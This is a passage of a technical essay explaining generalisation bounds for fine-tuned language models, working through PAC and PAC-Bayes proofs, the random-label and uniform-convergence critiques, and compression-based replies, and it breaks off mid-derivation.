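# Generalisation bounds for fine-tuned language models: why they are usually vacuous and what they can show about alignment

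## What a generalisation bound says about a fine-tuned model

A generalisation bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Such theorems come from statistical learning theory and are decades older than language models. To build an assistant, a developer takes a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples to answer questions, refuse certain requests or write code that runs. The developer can observe how the model behaves on those examples, but users will give it prompts that nobody has tried. Generalisation bounds matter for alignment because researchers can use them to try to prove how the model will behave on new prompts from how it behaves on the examples.

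For most fine-tuned language models, the theorem is true and its conditions may even hold, but it only guarantees something like "at most 600% of the answers are wrong". Such a bound is called "vacuous". The simplest bound, which takes a few lines to prove, already shows why this happens.

### The gap and the two probabilities

Write $h$ for one particular model that training could have returned; the usual word is "hypothesis". Write $x_1,\dots,x_m$ for the $m$ training examples, which come from some distribution $\mathcal D$, and $R(h,x)$ for the loss of $h$ on the example $x$, a number that is higher the worse the model does. The training loss is the average over the training examples, and the population loss is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution:

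$$\hat R(h)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m R(h,x_i),\qquad R(h)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,[R(h,x)].$$

The generalisation gap is $R(h)-\hat R(h)$. Nobody can compute $R(h)$ directly, because nobody has the whole of $\mathcal D$. A generalisation bound gives an upper limit on $R(h)$ that can be computed from the training loss, the number of examples and some measure of how much freedom training had to change the model. Where developers measure a reward instead of a loss, the signs flip and the bound becomes a lower limit on the population reward.

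The standard form of the guarantee, "probably approximately correct" or PAC, goes back to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why it must allow for two kinds of failure. "Approximately" means that the model may err on a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of fresh examples, since ruling out every rare corner case could require seeing every possible input. "Probably" allows for a small probability $\delta$ that the training set is too unrepresentative for the guarantee to hold.

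A bound at 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$) means that if one repeated the whole procedure with new training sets, the true error would exceed the stated ceiling at most one time in twenty. The 95% is easily mistaken for the share of prompts the model answers correctly. The bound also covers only the average error, so a population error of 1% could be spread evenly across requests or fall entirely on one kind.

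### From one fixed model to a trained one

Start with a single model that somebody chose before looking at the data. Its losses on the $m$ examples are independent random numbers, and if they all lie in an interval of width $\Delta$, an inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding limits how far their average can stray from its expected value:

$$\Pr\big[R(h)\ge \hat R(h)+t\big]\le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2mt^2}{\Delta^2}\right).$$

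Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives a gap of at most $\Delta\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$. For 10,000 questions marked right or wrong ($\Delta=1$) and 95% confidence, this limit is 1.2 percentage points. An opinion poll's margin of error uses the same kind of reasoning.

The argument fails for a trained model, because training used the examples to choose it. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, on average about one of them will get all ten right by chance. Similarly, a model selected for its low loss on the training examples may owe some of that low loss to chance. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* that Hoeffding's inequality does not apply once $h$ depends on the whole training set, because its losses on the examples are then no longer independent.

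The repair is to cover every model that training could have returned, before seeing the data. Give each hypothesis a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most one; this set of weights is the prior. Then divide the permitted failure probability among the hypotheses in proportion, so that $h$ gets the share $P(h)\,\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each $h$ separately, calls for a margin $t(h)$ that satisfies

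$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2m\,t(h)^2}{\Delta^2}\right)=P(h)\,\delta .$$

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the "union bound"). So the chance that any hypothesis at all overshoots its margin is at most $\sum_h P(h)\,\delta\le\delta$. Solving for $t(h)$ gives the result: with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $h$ at once,

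$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}} .$$

Because the inequality holds for all hypotheses simultaneously, it holds for whichever one training picked, by whatever method.

Suppose a laboratory fixes 1,000 models in advance, tests them all on 10,000 questions and keeps the best. With equal weights, $P(h)=1/1000$, so the penalty is $\sqrt{(6.91+3.00)/20{,}000}$, or about 2.2 percentage points. If the best model got 12% of the questions wrong, its error on new questions of the same kind is, with 95% confidence, at most about 14.2%. The penalty is about one point larger than for a single fixed model, and searching a million candidates would raise it only to 2.9 points. The penalty grows this slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses in its account of the same proof.

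The weights in the prior also do not have to be equal. If the laboratory had put half of the total weight on one favourite and spread the rest over the other 999, the penalty would have fallen to 1.4 points for the favourite and risen to 2.3 for each of the others. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows with decision trees that extra weight tightens the bound if it is placed on the right hypotheses but can loosen it otherwise.

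The same formula covers neural networks because a computer stores each weight at finite precision, so the number of possible networks is finite, though enormous. If a model has seven billion 16-bit weights and the prior gives all settings equal probability, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about 78 billion. With 10,000 examples, the penalty is then almost 2,000 times the whole range of the loss. The penalty exceeds that range whenever $\ln(1/P(h))$ exceeds $2m$, so the usefulness of the bound depends on the prior. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), generalisation is controlled by which solutions are likely under the prior, not by how many solutions there are. One popular prior gives more weight to models with a short description. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single trained model to a probability distribution over models, and their penalty grows with the distance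 between that distribution and the prior.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the loss has a finite range, and that the weights do not depend on the data.

The independence condition is the difficult one for language, because successive words in a document depend heavily on each other. A corpus of nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore does not supply nine billion independent examples. Lotfi and colleagues counted whole documents instead, which makes $m$ far smaller. A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used an inequality for dependent sequences that let them count tokens again. But their bound limits only the expected loss on a newly drawn next token after contexts that occurred in training,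 so it does not cover new contexts.

The bound is also limited to one distribution. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are edible in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. A bound for the savannah doesn't apply to the rain forest, and a deployed model's prompts may similarly differ from its training prompts.

A loss that marks answers right or wrong has a finite range, but the usual loss in language modelling does not. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Lotfi and colleagues make the range finite by mixing each prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. If the uniform guess has weight $\alpha$ and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, no token's probability falls below $\alpha/V$, and the range becomes $\Delta=\log_2(1+(1-\alpha)V/\alpha)$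 bits per token. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so an even mixture gives a range of about 15.6 bits. Strictly, the bound then applies to the smoothed model and not to the original.

*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) states that the prior must be chosen before looking at the training data. Otherwise, one could put all the weight on the selected model afterwards, and the bound would not account for the search that found it. Researchers may still use some data to shape the prior if they keep it separate from the data on which they compute the training loss, or if they account for its influence. For the same reason, a researcher who tries $N$ settings of a training parameter and reports the best bound has to add $\log_2 N$ bits to the description of the model.

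The theorem places no requirements on the training algorithm, and the quantity it bounds need not be the one that training optimised. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) includes an experiment in which training uses a three-level reward but the bound is on plain accuracy.

### What counts as an example in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning includes several procedures, and $x$, $m$ and $R$ stand for different things in each. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a procedure that became a model for later work. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts, each paired with a good answer. The loss is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the good answer. Even at this stage,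 the loss can be an imperfect guide to the quality of the model's answers. The SFT models began to overfit on this loss after one pass through the data, but further passes improved people's ratings of the answers, so the team trained for sixteen passes.

The next stage is reward modelling, in which human labellers compare answers and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Each example is a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$. The loss is $-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeller to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. When they shuffled all the comparisons together as separate examples, the reward model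 overfitted in one pass, because comparisons within one ranking are strongly correlated. Grouping the comparisons by prompt stopped the overfitting. The defensible value of $m$ in a bound is therefore nearer to the number of prompts, 33,000, than to the much larger number of comparisons.

In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an example is a bare prompt. The model, which in this setting goes by the name of "policy", writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training pushes the expected score up. A penalty discourages the policy from departing from a reference policy, normally the SFT model:

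$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A bound at this step relates the average score on the training prompts to the average score on new prompts from the same source. It does not cover whether people would agree with the score.

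Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference triples themselves, with the loss

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

which falls as the policy raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference policy, more than the dispreferred one's. So the examples are those of reward modelling, although the model under training is the one that users will meet. This loss has no upper limit either, and the simple bound needs some truncation or a switch to a bounded measure, such as how often the policy ranks a pair wrongly.

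*Tülu 3* (2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR replaces the learned reward model with what *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as a deterministic, rule-based verifier, such as a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs unit tests on code. An example is again a prompt, and the measure is the expected reward over the prompts and the model's random choice of words. When the reward is 0 or 1, this measure is accuracy, which suits the theorem well.

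A finished assistant has usually been through more than one fine-tuning stage. The Tülu 3 recipe runs SFT, DPO and then RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that leading models by 2026 involve many iterative rounds. The model as a whole therefore has no single $m$ or $\mathcal D$, and a bound applies only to one stage and that stage's measure. If labellers in a later round compare answers from a model trained in an earlier round, the examples also depend on the earlier training. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning for reasoning each as the choice of a loss and a distribution. It adds that a PAC guarantee carries performance from seen to unseen examples under the same loss and distribution, but does not establish that a low expected loss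 achieves what the developer wanted.

### Charging only for the update

The theorem permits any prior that does not depend on the fine-tuning examples, so one can centre the prior on the base model and give the greatest weight to small or simple changes to it. The penalty then depends only on the update, not on the billions of numbers in the base model, because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, anyone who has the base model needs only the update to reconstruct the fine-tuned one. This is valid as long as the base model was complete before anybody drew the fine-tuning examples. If those examples were also in the pretraining corpus, the prior depends on them, which the theorem does not permit.

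Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which developers adopted to reduce the computing resources that fine-tuning needs, also makes the update smaller. It freezes each weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d\times k$, and trains only a correction $BA$, where $B$ is $d\times r$, $A$ is $r\times k$ and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this reduces the trainable numbers from 16.8 million to 65,536. But at 16 bits per number, with equal weight on every setting and 10,000 examples, the penalty for correcting that one matrix is still about six times the range of the loss. An informative bound therefore requires a much smaller update.

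Lotfi and colleagues measured how the base model affects the bound. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, one pretrained and one with random weights, using the same heavily compressed form of LoRA. On QQP, a dataset that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the bound on the error rate was 35.27% for the pretrained copy and 71.72% for the random one. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the bounds were 38.89% and 53.42%. The number of possible updates was the same for both copies, so the difference came from how well a small update to each could fit the data.

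### Three standards for "vacuous"

Whether an upper bound of 71.72% on a yes-or-no classifier's error is vacuous depends on the standard, and papers in this field use at least three.

The most lenient standard compares a bound with the trivial limit. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, call a bound vacuous if it allows, for example, an error above 100%. They left a model's weights unchanged and treated the wording of its prompt as the hypothesis, with another language model's probabilities as the prior. For a handwritten prompt that asked whether a text contained hate speech, one of their bounds was 1.977, or an error of at most 198%, while the error on test data was 14.5%. Their best bound was 0.468. A bound of 71.72% is not vacuous by this standard.

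The bound does not beat random guessing, which is right half of the time on a yes-or-no task. Lotfi and colleagues use the same standard for next-token prediction, where a uniform guess over $V$ tokens has an error of $1-1/V$. That standard is very easy to meet. One of their bounds counts as non-vacuous because it guarantees an error of no more than 96.17%, against 99.99% for guessing. Even on yes-or-no tasks, random guessing is a low standard if one answer is more common than the other, since a classifier that always gave the more common answer would beat it.

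A bound shows that fine-tuning improved a model only if it guarantees higher accuracy than the base model had. Suppose a base model answers 60% of four-way multiple-choice questions correctly, fine-tuning raises the training score to 80%, and the bound guarantees 55% on new questions. That guarantee is well above the 25% expected from random guessing, but fine-tuning could still have made the model worse. Zhu and colleagues therefore call their bounds non-vacuous only where they beat both random guessing and the base model's accuracy. Few published bounds have been tested against this standard.

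Researchers draw four different conclusions from these results. The most sceptical think that bounds for networks of this size are too loose to use, and that this failure shows the theory is missing whatever makes the networks generalise. Those who work on compression reply that the bounds are loose because the model is described wastefully, and that an update which fits into very few bits gives an informative bound. A third group sets aside the bound's value and studies how fast the gap shrinks as examples are added, or grows as the policy moves away from its reference. Finally, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua sample requirements instead of examples, where each requirement has its own loss and distribution, and ask whether a model that meets the requirements it was trained on also meets ones it has never seen.

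## The case that the bounds are too loose to use

The smallest standard form of LoRA already changes too many numbers for the simple bound. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give a minimum of 3 million trainable parameters for LoRA at rank 1 on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. What follows from that is arithmetic with the simple bound, not a published result. If each parameter takes 16 bits and the prior gives every setting equal weight, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is $3\times10^6\times16\times\ln 2$, or about 33 million. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the penalty is

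$$\sqrt{\frac{33{,}000{,}000+3}{2\times 10{,}000}}\approx 41$$

on a loss that cannot exceed 1. Bringing the penalty down to 10 percentage points would take about 1.7 billion examples, against the 13,000 or so in InstructGPT's first stage. Conversely, a developer who has 10,000 examples and wants a 10-point penalty can afford an update of about 284 bits, which is enough for seventeen 16-bit numbers.

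This could just mean that counting weight settings is a crude method. Learning theory has more refined measures of how much freedom training has, but sceptics argue that these fail as well, and that a more careful proof would not fix the problem.

### Networks that can fit any labels

Many settings of the weights give the same answers, so counting settings overstates a model's freedom to fit data. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is based on patterns of answers instead. For a class of yes-or-no classifiers, it is the largest number $v$ such that the class can label some set of $v$ inputs in all $2^v$ possible ways. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3 because they can divide some set of three points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen. Up to constants and logarithms, the generalisation gap is at most $\sqrt{v/m}$ for every hypothesis in the class and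 every distribution. This is a case of uniform convergence, meaning that training and population loss are close for all hypotheses in a class at once.

The bound is informative only if there are many more examples than the VC dimension $v$. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that $v$ can reach the order of $WL\log W$ for networks with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers. The VC dimension can therefore grow faster than the number of parameters, so using it in place of the count of settings does not make the bound informative for a large network.

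Rademacher complexity uses the actual training inputs instead of the worst possible ones. Flip a fair coin for each input $x_i$ to get a random label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, find the hypothesis that agrees best with those labels, and average over many rounds of coin flips:

$$\mathrm{Rad}_m(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right].$$

A single fixed hypothesis scores 0, because its agreements and disagreements with the coins cancel on average, while a class that can match every sequence of coin flips scores 1. For yes-or-no classifiers, the standard theorem limits the gap to $\mathrm{Rad}_m(\mathcal H)+3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$, so a score of 1 gives an error bound above 100%.

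Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran an experiment that closely resembles this definition. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, with a random one and trained standard image networks without changing any settings. With the true labels, an Inception network of 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on test images. With random labels, it still reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on test images, no better than guessing. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

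Both Inception runs used the same class of networks and the same images, so they had the same VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. Any bound that depends only on these must also hold for the random labels, where the gap was about 90 points, so it cannot guarantee a gap much below 90 points for the true labels, where the gap was about 14. Better constants would not help, because the bound does not depend on the labels, which distinguish the two runs. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to uniform stability, which also does not depend on the labels. Uniform stability means that replacing one training example changes the model's loss on any input by at most a small amount.

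The training error on the random labels was close to zero. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that it would have been high if training in practice reached only a small, simple part of the class, because simple networks could not have matched those labels.

These were image networks trained from scratch, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning. But the Inception network had about 33 parameters per image, and a rank-1 LoRA trained on 10,000 examples has 300 per example. That ratio doesn't prove that the adapter could memorise random labels, but it is high enough that we can't rule it out.

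### Measuring the size of the weights

A network with many weights might still be a simple function if the weights are small. Norm-based bounds therefore depend on the size of the weights rather than their number. They start from the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong one. If small changes to the network change this difference by less than the margin, the network's answers stay the same.

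The bound in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) has a penalty that, leaving out logarithms, is proportional to

$$\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt m}\;\prod_{k=1}^{L}\|W_k\|_2 ,$$

multiplied by a term for how far the weights are from a reference network. Here $B$ is the greatest length of an input, $\gamma$ is the margin and $\|W_k\|_2$, the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which layer $k$ can stretch any vector. The norms and the margin have to appear together. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every score, and so every margin, without changing a single answer. As *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains, a bound that divided by the margin alone could be made as small as one liked in this way.

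The product of the layers' stretch factors makes the penalty very large. If each of 32 layers can stretch a vector by a factor of 2, the product is about 4.3 billion. The penalty falls only with the square root of $m$, so offsetting this would take about $10^{19}$ times as many examples. Even at a factor of 1.1 per layer, the product is 21 and the required number of examples rises more than 400-fold. Real inputs are rarely stretched this much, since a vector would have to leave each layer pointing in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the product can be overly conservative because it ignores the particular shape of common activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers.

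Bounds for adapters keep this form. The bound in *BaRA* (2026), a method that chooses the rank of each adapter, contains a product of five norm limits, two of them for the low-rank matrices $A$ and $B$. *BQ-LoRA* (2026) avoids a product over layers because it proves its bound only for a single linear map with one output. The Rademacher complexity is then at most $\rho B/\sqrt m$, where $\rho$ limits the spectral norm, $B$ now limits the norm of the input, and $m$ is the number of examples. If $\rho=1$ and the input is a vector of 4,096 numbers of typical size 1, then $B=64$, and about 410,000 examples are needed to bring this limit down to 0.1. A language model applies hundreds of such maps.

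A large bound could still be useful if it fell when the test error fell. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked whether norm-based bounds shrink as training data are added. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one example at a time, until each network classified 99% of its training digits with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to $m^{-0.43}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $m$, and the bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. So ten times as much data cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of about 4.8 or more. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the result does not hold for every way of training, but it shows that the number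 of parameters is not the only source of the looseness.

### A bound that fails on good classifiers

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better choice of class could avoid these problems. The most favourable class contains only the classifiers that the training algorithm returns on the task. They constructed a task on which every classifier in this class has a population error of at most $\varepsilon$, but uniform convergence still gives a bound of at least $1-\varepsilon$.

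Each input in their example has two parts. The first part, $x_1$, is a short vector equal to $2yu$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$. It gives the label away completely. The second part, $x_2$, is pure noise with $D$ coordinates, where $D$ is much larger than $m$, and its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent. This gives the weights

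$$w_1=2mu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,x_{2,i},$$

so $w_1$ has picked up the signal and $w_2$ is the sum of the training examples' noise, each with the sign of its label.

The classifier is right when the score $y(w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2)$ is positive. The signal contributes $4m\|u\|^2=4$ to the score on any input. On a new input, the noise in $x_2$ is unrelated to $w_2$, so it contributes a random amount with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{m/D}$. With $D=1{,}024\,m$, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier errs on about 3 new inputs in 100,000. On a training input, $w_2$ contains that input's own noise, which adds about 32 and brings the score to about 36.

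Reversing the sign of every noise vector in the training set $S$, while leaving the signals and labels unchanged, gives a dataset $S'$. On these inputs the noise contributes about $-32$ and the score is about $-28$, so the classifier gets every one of them wrong. But the noise is symmetric around zero, so $S'$ was exactly as likely as $S$ to be drawn as the training set.

A uniform convergence bound cannot exclude all such pairs. A bound with confidence $1-\delta$ can exclude a fraction $\delta$ of the possible training sets, but the excluded sets must be the same for all classifiers. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, dropping every pair in which either $S$ or $S'$ is excluded removes at most half of the pairs. Some pair therefore remains in which the classifier trained on $S$ has a population error of at most $\varepsilon$ but an error of 1 on $S'$, so the bound must be at least $1-\varepsilon$.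 Restricting the class of classifiers further doesn't help, because it already contains only classifiers that training might return.

The argument depends on the bound being "two-sided", meaning it limits the absolute difference between training and population loss. Here the classifier does much worse on the sample $S'$ than on the population, which is not a problem for someone who wants only an upper limit on the population loss. A one-sided bound would limit only how far the population loss can exceed the sample loss, and in this example that excess is never more than $\varepsilon$. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their result would not apply to a truly one-sided bound. They reply that existing techniques control both directions, and they prove that PAC-Bayes bounds, which papers usually state as one-sided, are also nearly vacuous in their examples. The simple bound with a prior also controls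 both directions, because Hoeffding's inequality lets the same penalty, with $\ln(2/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$, limit the absolute difference.

To see whether ordinary training produces the same effect, they trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved every training point onto the other sphere and switched its label, and the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that large networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points. These distortions hardly affect test error, because a new input almost never falls inside one, but they make a uniform bound vacuous.

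### Whether the measures track the gap

A vacuous bound might still be worth computing if models with lower bounds generalised better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) for more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image networks. Their main analysis covers CIFAR-10 networks with all 2,187 combinations of three values for each of seven choices, such as depth, width, batch size and learning rate. They trained each network to the same training loss, then used rank correlation to compare each measure's ordering of the networks with their ordering by generalisation gap. The correlation is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and $-1$ for the reverse order.

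| Measure | What it uses | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 |
| VC dimension | number of parameters and layers | −0.251 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | effect of random changes to the weights | 0.293 |
| Path norm | products of weights along each path through the network | 0.373 |
| Sharpness | effect of the worst small change to the weights | 0.400 |
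| Sharpness, scaled to each weight's size | the same, with larger changes to larger weights | 0.484 |

A correlation of $-0.537$ means that the measure put roughly three out of four pairs of networks in the wrong order. A developer who picked the network with the lower spectral bound would usually have picked the worse one. The best measures in the table do better than chance, but they fall short of the 0.714 reached by the true gap with a little random noise added.

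The follow-up study *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) used a stricter test, judging each measure across a range of training conditions and not just on average. By that test, no existing measure beat a coin flip. The study also found that most measures do predict the effect of adding training data, which is in tension with Nagarajan and Kolter's finding on MNIST that bounds grow with more data. The training method probably matters here, since their bounds also behaved better with larger batches. All of these experiments used image networks, so it is unclear how the measures would rank for adapters on language models.

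In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why so many generalisation bounds are loose. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the population loss for every training algorithm and every data distribution. They prove that for an overparameterised model (roughly, one with many more parameters than training examples), no bound computed only from the training data, the trained model and its model class can be uniformly tight.

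The proof starts with $v$ images that a class of networks can label in every possible way. Suppose training on at most half of them returns a network $h$ that labels all the training images correctly. If the true labels of the other images match those $h$ gives, its error is 0. If they are unrelated to $h$, it gets about half of them wrong, for an error of at least 1/4 over all the images. The training data and the network are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only these gives the same estimate of the error in both, and that estimate is off by at least 1/8 in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that such failures affect about half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution in this setting.

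Taking the training algorithm into account helps only partly. Their other main result is that, under certain conditions, an algorithm that learns some family of tasks well cannot have a bound that is tight on all tasks. For one group of algorithms and tasks with eleven possible labels, any estimate of the error is off by about 0.45 with probability at least 0.4, which is little better than flipping a coin. They conclude that anyone who proposes a bound for large networks should state which distributions or algorithms it is meant for.

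### What the other side can answer

Gastpar and colleagues themselves mention the most direct answer to their theorem, which is that nobody may need uniform tightness. A developer with one model and one task can use a bound of 15% even if the same formula would give a useless value on another task. Fine-tuning also supplies the kind of assumption that Gastpar and colleagues ask for. A prior centred on the base model assumes that the task needs only a small change to that model, and this assumption worked in the GPT-2 experiments of Lotfi and colleagues.

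The random-label experiment is also limited in scope, because it rules out only bounds that assign the same penalty to every model in a class. With unequal prior weights, each model has its own penalty, and a network that has learned real categories may have a much shorter description than one that has memorised 50,000 random labels, which one can check by measurement.

Nagarajan and Kolter also rely on specific constructions. They prove that uniform convergence fails in certain settings, but say it may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Preference training includes such a term, a penalty for departing from the reference policy, although nobody has shown that this penalty removes the distortions.

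A more technical defence comes from Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They accept that uniform convergence fails for the trained model $h$ and apply it to a surrogate $Q$, a model (or a random choice among models) that behaves like $h$ but depends less on the details of the training data. The expected gap then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb E[R(h)-\hat R(h)]=\mathbb E[R(h)-R(Q)]+\mathbb E[R(Q)-\hat R(Q)]+\mathbb E[\hat R(Q)-\hat R(h)].$$

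The middle part is the surrogate's own generalisation gap, which uniform convergence can bound. The first and last parts measure how far the surrogate differs from the real model, one on new data and the other on the training data.

They work this out for an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. Inputs are strings of $2d$ bits, and the classifier is wrong only on the opposites of the training strings, which have every bit flipped. Its error is tiny, but a training set made of those opposites would have been just as likely, so the uniform bound is close to 1. The surrogate discards the first $k$ bits of each training string and averages over all the ways of filling them in. It has the same expected population error as the original classifier, but it no longer fails systematically on the opposites, because the remaining bits do not identify them exactly. For strings of 100 bits and 10,000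 examples, their formula limits the expected gap to about 14% if the surrogate discards 20 bits per string and to about 0.013% if it discards 30.

This shows that uniform convergence can be part of an explanation even where its direct use fails. It is much less help to someone who wants a numerical bound for a fine-tuned model. To build the surrogate, Negrea and colleagues had to know the input distribution and the labelling rule. In their other example, a linear regression, the surrogate is the model fitted to noise-free labels. Nobody has this information for a set of user prompts. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) expresses a similar reservation about this line of work, which needs either a surrogate or a restricted problem.

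The remaining reply is to prove the bound for a compressed version of the model. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, setting the noise weights $w_2$ to zero leaves a classifier with very few parameters, a low test error and an informative bound. They object that this would not fully explain why the original classifier generalises, and their theorem rules out extending the bound to it. This objection is serious for someone who wants to explain deep learning, but a developer who wants a guarantee can avoid it by deploying the compressed model. The compressed update then has to be both good enough to use and very short. With 10,000 examples and a 10-point penalty, it can be at most 284 bits long, compared with 48 million bits for a rank-1 LoRA.

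## The case that compression makes the bounds informative

The figure of 48 million bits assumes each number is stored separately at 16 bits. Trained networks rarely need that much precision. Rounding their weights, setting many of them to zero or adding a little noise usually doesn't change their answers much. Researchers who work on compression therefore base the penalty on the shortest description of the model they can find. By that measure, even some language models with billions of weights have bounds far better than random guessing.

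### From PAC-Bayes to description length

In a PAC-Bayes bound, a probability distribution $Q$ over models, which training may choose after seeing the data, takes the place of the single trained model. For a prior $P$ and a loss between 0 and 1, Madras and colleagues give this standard form, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(m/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

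Here $R(Q)$ and $\hat R(Q)$ are the population and training loss, averaged over models drawn from $Q$.

Spreading $Q$ over many models lowers the penalty when the exact weights don't matter. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training sets this weight to 0.5. If the network works just as well with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the weight, $Q$ can be a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The divergence is then about 1.9 nats, or 2.8 bits, compared with 16 bits for storing the weight in full.

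If $Q$ puts all its probability on one model $h$, the divergence equals $\ln(1/P(h))$, and the formula is almost the same as the simple bound. What remains is to choose a prior that gives plausible models a large weight. One choice is to fix a code in advance, such as a file format with its decompression program, and to let a model's weight fall by half with every bit of its description. A model that takes $C$ bits then has a weight of about $2^{-C}$. Because there are $2^C$ strings of $C$ bits for every length $C$, the weights must also shrink slowly with $C$ to keep their sum finite, which adds a term of $2\ln C$. For a loss with range $\Delta$, the bound becomes

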